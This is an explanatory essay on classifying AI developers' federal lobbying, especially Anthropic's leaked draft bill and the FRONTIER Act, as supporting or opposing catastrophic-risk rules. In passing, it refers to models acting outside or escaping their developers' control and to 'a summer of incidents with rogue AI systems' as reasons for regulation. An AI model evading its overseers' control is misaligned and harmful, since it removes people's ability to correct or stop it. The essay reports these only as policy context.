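# Classifying AI company lobbying as supporting or opposing catastrophic-risk measures

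## What a lobbying report shows and what it leaves out

Lobbying is trying to influence public officials' decisions, usually by meeting, calling or writing to them on behalf of someone with a stake in the result. The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) started lobbying late but have since expanded it quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $360,000 on US federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

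The public can see such figures because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations to file them. A company must disclose how much it spends and which subjects its lobbyists raise, but not what it wants. The federal form has no space for the direction of a piece of lobbying, which is whether it supports a catastrophic-risk measure, opposes one, or does neither. A catastrophic-risk measure is a law, rule or government programme meant to keep AI from causing mass death or damage on a comparable scale.

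### What the law counts as lobbying

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive lobbying filings and explain the law's terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A lobbying contact is any spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about subjects listed in the statute. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, the heads and senior officers of departments, lower-level political appointees, and generals and admirals. Lobbying activities include contacts and the planning, research and background work behind them, so if a policy analyst spends a week on a memo for a colleague to give to a Senate aide, that week counts as lobbying activity.

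Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is someone who is paid to lobby, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs exceed, or are likely to exceed, $16,000 a quarter. An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Every sizeable AI company in Washington is far above these thresholds.

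Registrants must file a quarterly report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. It includes one spending total, which is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, and general issue codes, which are three-letter labels for broad areas such as defence or the computer industry. Under each code, the filer describes in free text the specific issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, then names the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and any foreign entity with an interest in the matter. The form covers nothing else of substance. Registrants also report political contributions twice a year on form LD-203.

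The information filers report is mostly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, samples the reports every year. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO estimated from a sample of 101 reports that lobbyists could produce documents to confirm the income or expenses on 94 percent of reports and all the issue codes on 87 percent. GAO did not check whether filers supported or opposed a measure, because they don't have to report their position.

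One might hope that the free text makes up for this. The Clerk and the Secretary are strict about it, up to a point. In the U.S. House of Representatives guidance they call a bare bill number inadequate, because a member of the public would have to look elsewhere to learn what the bill was about. Their model answers show where the strictness stops. In one, a client hires lobbyists to pursue a bill that would suspend the tariff on a certain chemical for a time, and the proper entry reads "temporary tariff suspension for chemical X (S.123)". A domestic manufacturer of chemical X that hired lobbyists to kill the same bill could copy that entry word for word. Nothing stops a filer from adding "support for" in front, but nothing in the guidance asks for it either. (Some states do make lobbyists register a stance on each bill.)

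### One report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 is a good example because it is more detailed than most. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. It filed the report on July 20, the last day allowed.

The first lines of the report give the filer's address, its identification numbers and the quarter. An outside firm enters its income from the client on line 12. Anthropic employs its own lobbyists, so it enters its expenses on line 13. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put those expenses for the quarter at nearly $2 million. The filer picks an accounting method on line 14. For the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) entered $1,560,000 and used Method A, which follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions.

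Lines 15 to 19 repeat for each issue code. Anthropic used seven codes: computer industry, science and technology, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. Line 16 lists the specific issues, so a reader would look there for a position. Anthropic listed 25 entries on the computer-industry page. Nine are headings that start with "Matters related to", and the rest name bills, the federal budget and one export rule. The science page repeats all 25. The defence page repeats 18 of them, and the health and energy pages have one each.

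Perhaps three of the entries clearly concern catastrophic risk, or could: AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", AI "Oversight", and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. After the Act's name, Anthropic wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds very little for a bill with AI in its title. None of the 25 entries includes a word for support or opposition. Anthropic may have asked for the Safeguards Act as it stood, asked for a weaker or stronger version, or only answered a staffer's technical questions about it.

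Anthropic listed both chambers of Congress, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury on line 17, and seven lobbyists on line 18. A chief executive who occasionally flies in to see senators would normally fall short of the 20 percent test, so the company would include the cost of the trip in its total but would not list the executive on line 18. Line 19 is for foreign entities. The remaining lines record changes of address, departing lobbyists, affiliates and criminal convictions.

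The same wording can cover different lobbying from one quarter to the next. Anthropic listed "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" in both the first and second quarters. (Export controls restrict what may go abroad; distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.) In June, between the two filings, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the company's models were unavailable while it rushed to negotiate, as Axios reported. The second-quarter heading may well cover requests to lift a restriction on Anthropic's own products, along with whatever the company had already been asking for about other companies' products. The only visible sign of a change is that line 17 newly lists Commerce and the Treasury.

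Readers can sometimes tell from the news which side a company took. Anthropic also listed procurement by the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), supply chain risk and "Acceptable Use Policy". Anyone who had followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models could tell which side its lobbyists took. Without that news coverage, a reader could just as easily interpret the entry the wrong way.

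Other filers write far less. *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, lists "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" on its computer-industry page. From an entry like that, a reader has to guess even the subject of the lobbying. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post about an attempt to sort AI lobbying reports by topic, describes a related problem with the word "safety", which filers use both for protecting children from harmful content and for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic's report at least lets a reader separate the two, since it names the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, which concern children, and puts them on the consumer-safety page.

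### Who lobbies, and what the measures ask

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American frontier developers. Google and Meta are also large technology firms that, like Microsoft and Amazon, have business in Washington unrelated to frontier models. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm. Meta's filings earlier in the year covered encryption and cross-border data flows as well as AI, according to Axios.

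The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which sell the processors developers use to train their models, both lobbied in early 2026 on changes to the export rules for chips. Trade associations lobby on behalf of many member companies. The Data Center Coalition, for example, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times what it spent a year earlier. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, calculated that eleven large technology, social media and AI companies and their leading associations reported a total of $41.8 million in lobbying spending for the first half of 2026. Nonprofit groups that campaign for stricter AI rules also employ lobbyists and file the same form.

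A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It reports its election spending to the Federal Election Commission, and none of that spending appears on an LD-2.

Catastrophic-risk measures differ greatly in what they would require of a developer. The mildest common requirement is to publish a safety plan stating which dangerous abilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Many measures also require the developer to tell the government, usually within a fixed time, about serious incidents such as the theft of a model or a model acting outside its operators' control. Some require outside audits of whether the developer followed its plan. The strongest let a public body delay or forbid a model's release or even its training.

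These demands become more burdensome for the company in roughly that order, so a developer can sincerely want published safety plans while its lobbyists try to remove the blocking power from the same bill. Line 16 of the lobbying report combines all of this in a single entry.

### "All of the money"

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, on October 21, the day after third-quarter reports were due, put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the quarter, 23 percent more than in the previous one. The reporter, Nick Schwellenbach, quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that elected officials were in an interesting position because "all of the money is on the side of no ...". Schwellenbach also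 wrote, without elaborating, that "Company stances on regulation do vary, with some favoring more oversight."

If some of these companies favour more oversight and are spending millions on lobbying, it is hard to see how all of that money can be spent opposing it. But nothing in the LD-2 reports contradicts either speaker.

Steinhauser infers the direction of the lobbying from motive and timing. He argues that the companies raised their spending because the public was demanding accountability and regulation. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills relating to AI, and the American Action Forum, the think tank whose count POGO used, classed about half of them as aimed at mitigating harms. Firms generally lobby against new costs, so opposition is a reasonable first guess for an industry one knows nothing else about. Schwellenbach presumably infers the direction from the companies'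 public positions. Neither can have got it from the forms, because Line 16 would look the same whether Anthropic's lobbyists had spent the whole spring urging senators to pass a tough version of the Safeguards Act or trying to gut the bill.

The best defence of Steinhauser is that a company can praise regulation in public while its lobbyists criticise every bill that would bring it about, and the LD-2 would not show this. However, congressional aides talk to each other and to reporters, so a company that endorses a bill by name and then works against it in private may be found out. How far to trust a public endorsement as evidence of private requests is disputed, and settling the question in any given case takes evidence from outside the disclosure system.

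The two remarks also use different units, since Steinhauser was talking about dollars and Schwellenbach about companies. A developer might favour oversight and still devote most of its lobbying budget to procurement, energy and child safety, so most of its spending would neither support nor oppose catastrophic-risk measures. Anthropic's form gives one total for everything on its seven pages. Nvidia's share of the $7.5 million is also hard to classify, because a chipmaker's lobbying on export rules differs from lobbying on safety plans or audits.

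Steinhauser's remark covered campaign money as well as lobbying, and the direction of campaign money is easier to see. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes a gift from Anthropic to Public First, an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. "All of the money" is therefore literally wrong. It has some merit as a complaint about the balance, though one gift and one group's budget are little evidence about the whole field.

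Even a company's public position can be hard to classify. *Sam Altman* (2026), the Revolving Door Project's hostile profile of OpenAI's chief executive, reports that OpenAI backed the executive order of June 2, 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government their models for a cybersecurity evaluation up to 30 days before release. Someone who compares the order with no review will count OpenAI's backing as support for oversight, while someone who suspects the company wanted a voluntary scheme to head off a binding one will count it as opposition.

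## Choosing the yardstick for support and opposition

The two readers of the June executive order agree about what OpenAI did, but they disagree about the order's baseline, which is what a proposal is compared with. Until someone settles on a baseline, the sentence "OpenAI supports oversight" is neither true nor false.

Suppose a bill would make developers hire an outside auditor every year, and a company's lobbyists ask for an audit every second year instead. No federal statute currently requires audits, so the company has asked Congress to impose them relative to current law, but to halve their number relative to the bill. Both descriptions are accurate, so readers learn very little from a list of "supporters" and "opponents" that doesn't state its baseline.

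### How LobbyMap gets its baseline

The best-developed system for scoring corporate lobbying covers climate policy, where its creators could use an existing baseline. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, runs LobbyMap, which covered about 600 large companies and 300 industry groups as of September 2024. Its staff gather public evidence on each (consultation responses, executives' statements, financial filings, press reports), mark it on a five-point scale and combine the marks into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 75 means broad support for policies that fit the Paris Agreement. Below 50, lower scores mean stronger opposition.

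InfluenceMap uses two outside benchmarks, rather than its staff's own judgment, to decide which climate policies are good. The main one comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The panel has set out how energy, land use and technology would have to change to hold warming to about 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The supporting benchmark is the proposals and stated aims of the public bodies responsible for carrying out each country's climate plan.

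If such a body proposed ending sales of petrol cars by 2035, in a country whose law sets no end date, and a carmaker lobbied for 2045, the carmaker could truthfully say that it supports phasing out petrol cars. LobbyMap would still count the request against it, and the carmaker could not blame the scorer's politics, because the scorer did not choose the 2035 date.

This method would be very hard to apply to AI. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal, and climate models link emissions to temperature well enough for scientists to work out, for example, how quickly coal must be phased out. No treaty sets a tolerable level of catastrophic AI risk. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has a credible figure for how much a yearly audit lowers it. The nearest counterpart to the climate panel is the International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts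 led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments. It reviews the evidence on capabilities and risks but doesn't recommend particular policies.

The government benchmark transfers even worse, because it only works if the government is trying to solve the problem. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at the legal think tank LawAI, writes that the White House spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Its tone changed, he writes, because of the unprecedented hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026. If a scorer had used the administration's proposals as the benchmark before then, companies that lobbied against state safety laws would have received top marks.

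### Current law, pending bills or expert opinion

A coder has to pick a baseline and defend the choice. Current law is the easiest to state and the easiest for readers to check. But federal statutes require so little of frontier developers that nearly any proposal counts as support, even a company's request for a law that would have it publish one page a year.

Current law is also less fixed than it sounds. The Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, and Bullock describes the result as a de facto licensing regime with doubtful legal footing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force more recently gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A coder has to decide whether improvised powers like these belong to the baseline. If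 they do, a bill that replaced them with a slower procedure overseen by a judge might count as a step backwards.

The bill as introduced is a better yardstick for ordinary lobbying, since it is usually the text that lobbyists are reacting to. A company that asks for a weaker version opposes the bill to that extent, and the coder can cite the clause. But the classification then depends on how the sponsor drafts the bill. If the sponsor includes demands he expects to trade away, every company that lobbies to trim them will look opposed to safety, while the same companies will look supportive if he settles the text with industry beforehand.

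Bills also change while keeping the same name, so "supports the FRONTIER Act" now has at least two meanings. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the act in July 2026 with a clause overriding some state laws. Trahan's revised version, out by early December, does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

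Measuring a company's lobbying against the strongest bill with a chance of passing comes closest to showing whether the lobbying made the world safer than it would otherwise have been, which is probably what readers want to know. But this requires forecasting which bills could pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On a hard-headed view, no federal bill had a chance of passing in 2026, so the yardstick becomes current law.

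The forecast also depends on the companies. In an early December reply to critics, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, never had any prospect of becoming law in its original form because it needed at least one large AI company to stay neutral and all of them detested it. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) prints the reply in full in Chinese translation. Amodei may well be right about the politics, but a coder who lowers the bar because a bill could not have passed lets the industry lower it by objecting loudly enough. Anyone who uses this baseline should judge a bill's chances by factors the companies control less directly, such as sponsors in both parties or a committee vote.

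Expert opinion is the closest substitute for the climate panel, and it could work for questions on which experts agree, but they are divided over the bills. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but also that enacting it as written would do net harm. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of the relevant experts also work for the companies whose lobbying is being scored.

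Experts are more useful for judging single provisions (for example, whether an unlicensed auditor would catch anything) than for supplying the baseline. The most practical pair of baselines is current law and a named version of a pending bill. Neither requires a forecast, and a reader who distrusts the coder can look up both.

### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill on frontier AI that Anthropic's staff had shared privately with congressional offices. The draft is a good test case because its full text is public and informed people have interpreted it in opposite ways.

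*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the leaked bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

To get the model off the market, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and show that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but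 not those on child safety and civil rights.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

**Compared with no federal law** on frontier AI, the draft clearly counts as support, because outside evaluation, a duty to warn the government and a legal way to stop a model would all be new. Anthropic's first public statement invites this comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill would put into law the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it had been promoting since June, and that Congress should act on it.

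One clause in the draft is hard to classify. If it means that no other official may suspend a model, the government might lose the power it used against Fable 5 in June. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft does not replace export controls or other national security authorities. A coder should read the clause rather than rely on the company or its critics, and record the provision as unclear if the text doesn't settle the question.

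The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, sets duties that rise with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties include model cards (published summaries of a model's abilities and test results), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by outside organisations. Those organisations need a licence, whereas under Anthropic's draft evaluators certify themselves and Commerce never gets the power to set standards for them. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, objects that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

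The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ more on the power to block a model. Under the Act as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce can directly suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The developer gets a quick hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until Commerce persuades a judge to block it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft tells the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

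Some of the terms that drew attention appear in both bills. Like the draft, the FRONTIER Act ties its emergency power to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, makes one Commerce procedure the only federal route for restricting a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and overrides state law on the same three subjects. A critic may dislike these terms, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic asked for less than the FRONTIER Act provides. Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, with good provisions on the labs' security and coverage of containment failures and the risks of automating AI research.

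The draft opposes what FRONTIER would have done on evaluators and blocking, but it supports more than FRONTIER on security. Most readers would call the draft weaker overall, because the power to stop a model matters most when all other safeguards have failed.

Whether proposing a weaker bill counts as opposing a stronger one depends on what the offices that received it would otherwise have done. Anthropic's text could draw members away from FRONTIER, or it could win over members who would otherwise have backed nothing. Hashim assumes mostly the first, because he thought Congress was open to tougher rules after a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems and that a weak law could close off the chance to pass them. Cimino hints at the second in his reply, where he wrote that some members are reluctant to pass anything that does not also constrain regulation. Neither gives a count of members,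 and outsiders rarely get one. A coder can still record that the text is weaker than FRONTIER without guessing at its effect.

The draft would displace the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Compared with those laws, its disclosure and incident-reporting duties are much the same, but federal. The draft and the state laws also differ little on auditing. Illinois requires audits by people with "demonstrated competence", which is more than self-certification, but the company pays the auditor there too. In July, Bullock predicted a race to the bottom under the Illinois scheme, and he later predicted the same for Anthropic's.

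Bullock had also argued that federal law could fix this, because a federal agency can write detailed rules and license auditors in a way that Illinois cannot. Anthropic's draft would have moved auditing to the federal level without giving Commerce the power to do either, so it would have lost the main advantage he saw in the move.

The draft's effect on blocking models is disputed. It gives the federal government a court procedure that no state law supplies, but Hashim reports that it also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin concluded that this probably makes a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. Cimino answers that the draft preserves state common law on liability, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. But liability normally provides compensation after harm has occurred, and Calvin's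 point was about preventing it.

| Part of the draft | No federal law | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Existing state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Supports | Opposes | Roughly neutral |
| Power to block a model | Supports | Opposes | Disputed |
| Security, containment, automated research | Supports | Supports | Unclear |
| Overriding state law | Does not arise | Opposes, slightly | Opposes |

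The bottom row shows why the company looks best when the baseline is "no federal law." A comparison with that baseline includes what the draft would add to federal law but leaves out what it would take from the states.

### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics within days in a post quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He wrote that the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked what that would look like. He said it left out newer ideas that the company had not yet worked into policy language, and that its damage thresholds came directly from California law and might need another look. In his view, the bar for blocking a model should protect against abuse but not be so high that nobody ever uses the power to block.

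He went further on state law, saying Anthropic would rewrite the language to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to Cimino's comparison of the court procedure to the handling of urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that those are ordinary dangers that can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He noted that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice. He wanted the model taken down before the matter was argued.

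Amodei made the best case for court review in his December post. He argued that officials with unlimited power to block a release never have to explain themselves and so tend to become lax about what they approve, while officials who must justify each decision to a judge become stricter and more careful. A rule that sounds permissive may therefore be the tougher one. This is plausible, but he gives no example of an agency that behaved this way, and his argument is a better reason to make officials explain their decisions than to make them wait for a court's permission. The FRONTIER Act as introduced already required written findings and a prompt hearing, and it let the order take effect in the meantime.

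Amodei also conceded that Anthropic should not have packaged the text as something that looked like a complete bill, and that its override of state law was too broad. He said he had not read it himself because he did not regard it as a serious push to pass a law. In October, however, the spokesperson had said that Congress should act on these proposals. Amodei was unsure whether a revised version would again be legislative language or a looser framework for members of Congress to borrow from. He said Anthropic would back mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a waiting period to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and the power to stop a release on safety grounds, with federal law mainly setting minimum standards that states could exceed.

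The October text and the December statement should be coded as separate entries, each with its own date, because the later statement doesn't change what Anthropic presented to lawmakers in October. Compared with existing state laws, the December statement counts as support, since federal rules that serve as a floor don't weaken them. Critics may suspect that the leak caused the change of tone. Whether motive should affect the coding is a separate question, and both entries are accurate either way.

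### Preemption

Preemption, meaning a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, is the hardest position to classify because almost nobody proposes it alone. Proposals usually combine it with federal safety rules, with one included as a concession to win support for the other, so a company that supports the package has supported both.

Backing the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws would seem to count as opposition under any baseline, since the deal would have replaced those laws with what Bullock calls "essentially nothing". In May of that year, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Obernolte supported the ban and Anthropic opposed it. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt it.

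Current law doesn't quite work as the baseline for the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 no state had yet enacted a law on frontier AI safety, so a coder who applied that baseline strictly would find no catastrophic-risk measure for the moratorium to remove and would have to mark its backers as neutral. The backers were opposing the laws states were about to pass, but coding them that way adds a forecast to the baseline. In this case the forecast is easy to defend, since legislatures had safety bills in progress and California enacted one that September.

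The Great American AI Act offered much more federal regulation in exchange for preempting state law. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on June 4. It would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

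Some commentators thought the clause would affect only the handful of state frontier-safety laws. Bullock would have welcomed that, since he considers it a very reasonable compromise for federal audit and reporting rules to replace their state equivalents. But he doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, and judges interpreting similar wording elsewhere have considered a state law's effects as well as its formal subject. When California banned the sale of certain pork, the Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from issuing.

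The draft also defined development broadly, to include choosing training objectives and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. On that reading, it would have overridden a Texas law against building AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden state laws on children's use of chatbots, where a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model.

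Bullock worried more about the draft's effect on future state laws. He expected AI risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have found it far easier than Congress to legislate on AI. If a federal law stopped them, the country might be left with good but inadequate 2026 rules until Congress agreed on better ones. He therefore judged the draft "net-negative" as written, though he praised its federal half.

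Readers who accept all of this can still disagree with the verdict, because it depends on how many strong state laws they expect and how quickly they think Congress would act again. Someone who expects the states to do little should view the trade more favorably. Bullock himself warned that rejecting the bill outright would leave the executive branch to improvise, as it had with Fable 5.

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Cimino dates the same view to 2024. A conditional position like this is hard to code as support or opposition until someone tests the condition. The October draft was a test because it showed what federal law Anthropic was willing to circulate in exchange for blocking state rules. Mowshowitz judged that it fell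 well short of the "very strong federal standard" Cimino described. This suggests also comparing a company's text with its published principles, which requires no outside benchmark.

Bullock's idea of a one-for-one exchange supplies the most workable test for preemption clauses. The coder lists each state rule that the clause would displace and checks whether the same bill contains a federal rule at least as strong. The moratorium fails for every state rule it would displace. The Great American AI Act fails on the Texas law and perhaps the chatbot laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does better, since it preempts state rules only on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and it has federal versions of all three. However, its text doesn't tie the preemption to the federal duties, so the preemption could survive if a court struck down the duties. Anthropic's draft does about as well on disclosure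 and reporting but fails on the states' power to suspend a model.

The test leaves out future laws, which Bullock thinks matter more. To account for them, the coder can record how long the preemption lasts and whether a federal agency may tighten the rules during that time. A three-year preemption with an agency that can write new rules is a smaller loss to the states than an indefinite one that only Congress can revise. Hashim faulted Anthropic's draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

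Baselines for preemption also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the leading federal proposal would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. By early December three serious bills were under discussion, and Hashim and colleagues note that none preempts stronger state laws. The first is the revised FRONTIER Act. The second, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow, though most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

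A company that consistently asked for narrow preemption in exchange for decent federal rules would have looked like a moderating influence in June and like it was slowing the process in December.

### Do weak bills matter?

Some people who follow these fights have a reasonable case for thinking that mild bills hardly matter as evidence of either support or opposition. xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that, in Bullock's description, covers its approach to risk only in cursory, general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make it do better. A federal version of the same duty would add little to laws that three states already have. If complying with such a law takes a company almost no effort, endorsing it is just as easy, and a coder who counts the endorsement as support is giving credit for little more than courtesy.

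Bullock answers that a federal law would build the capacity to regulate. If AI turns out to be as dangerous as many fear, the federal government will have to regulate it seriously, and an agency cannot acquire the staff and expertise for that within months. A modest programme started now would give it a head start. Rulemaking power also lets an agency set a minimum quality for the published documents, something California lacks.

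Amodei gives a political version of the argument. He wrote that Anthropic presented California's 2025 transparency law as a beginning, and that its passage made it possible to push stronger bills in other states, including Florida, Utah and Massachusetts. He is defending his own record, and the later bills might have come anyway.

Both answers assume that a weak law can be strengthened later. A weak law that stops the states from acting and gives no agency the power to tighten it may do more harm than no law, so a company's support for it matters a good deal. A coder therefore shouldn't mark all support for weak bills as neutral. It works better to record the strength of the measure in one column and whether the company supports or opposes it in another. A company that endorses only a published safety plan is then recorded as supporting a weak measure. LobbyMap also reports how actively a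 company lobbies separately from which way it leans.

### Publishing the baseline

Coders should state the baseline next to every code, with its date and version, and show the result under at least two baselines. One should be the law in force, both state and federal, and another should be a specific pending bill, identified by its number and the date of its text. If the two results agree, the classification is fairly safe from the charge that the coder chose the baseline to suit the answer. If they disagree, the coder should report both and name the provision that causes the difference.

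The entry for Anthropic's October draft might read, "Compared with state and federal law in force on October 16, 2026, the draft is mixed, because it adds a federal way to block models but removes the states' power to suspend them. Compared with H.R. 9925 as introduced on July 23, 2026, it is weaker on licensing evaluators and blocking models but stronger on security."

This will annoy people who want a one-word label for each company, and it lets the company and its critics quote whichever half they prefer, but they can already do that by choosing a baseline and not mentioning it.

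## Finding out what a company asked for

After choosing a bill and a date to compare against, the coder has to find out what the company requested. The LD-2 doesn't include this, so the coder has to work it out from legislative records, letters, news reports and occasionally leaks. These sources often disagree, and some deserve far more weight than others.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence of a company's position is stronger when it is specific and when the company would take a risk by misrepresenting its position. If a lobbyist sends a Senate aide replacement wording for an audit clause, that wording may end up in the bill, so the company has little reason to propose something it would not want enacted. A chief executive's statement at a conference that AI needs sensible rules is weaker evidence because it is too vague to enact.

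| Evidence, best first | How specific | What it would cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Requested amendments and marked-up text | Clause by clause | A lot, since lawmakers may adopt the text |
| Registered positions | One bill, usually one word | A fair amount, since lawmakers and rivals can see the entry |
| Letters and testimony | Varies, but often names provisions | Some, since critics can quote them back |
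| Released or leaked internal papers and meeting notes | Often only the subject and the general drift | Hard to fake if an official wrote them, but officials can misunderstand |
| Press statements | A bill or a topic | Little |
| Executives' general remarks | None | Almost nothing |

A leaked markup belongs in the top row with other markups, because the leak doesn't change what the company asked for. The fourth row is for private papers that contain no proposed text.

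An amendment shows what a company wanted to change in a bill, but not whether it wanted the amended bill to pass. A company that hopes a bill will fail may still ask for softer wording in case it passes. A registered position, which is a stance on a bill that an organisation has put on an official record, can show whether the company wanted the bill to pass. But a position recorded only as "support" leaves out any changes the company asked for, so a coder should look for both amendments and positions.

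Private documents have an advantage over public ones because the company wrote them for people who could act on them and had no public audience to please. But they reach the public very unevenly. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a company's markup of a bill normally stays in the congressional office unless someone leaks it, and leakers have their own reasons. The European Commission has to release records of many of its dealings with lobbyists on request. A company that lobbies in both places will therefore tend to look worse in Brussels, simply because more of its requests there become public.

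### States that make lobbyists take a side

Several US states collect lobbying information that the federal form leaves out. *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), a memo from Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in New York, gives examples. Lobbyists in Nebraska report whether they support or oppose a bill. Lobbyists in Montana report whether they were seeking support, opposition or modification of an official action. Those in Wisconsin state a position and upload supporting documents, such as memos. Idaho's rule requires lobbyists to name the items they worked on within a spending bill, but not to say whether they supported or opposed them.

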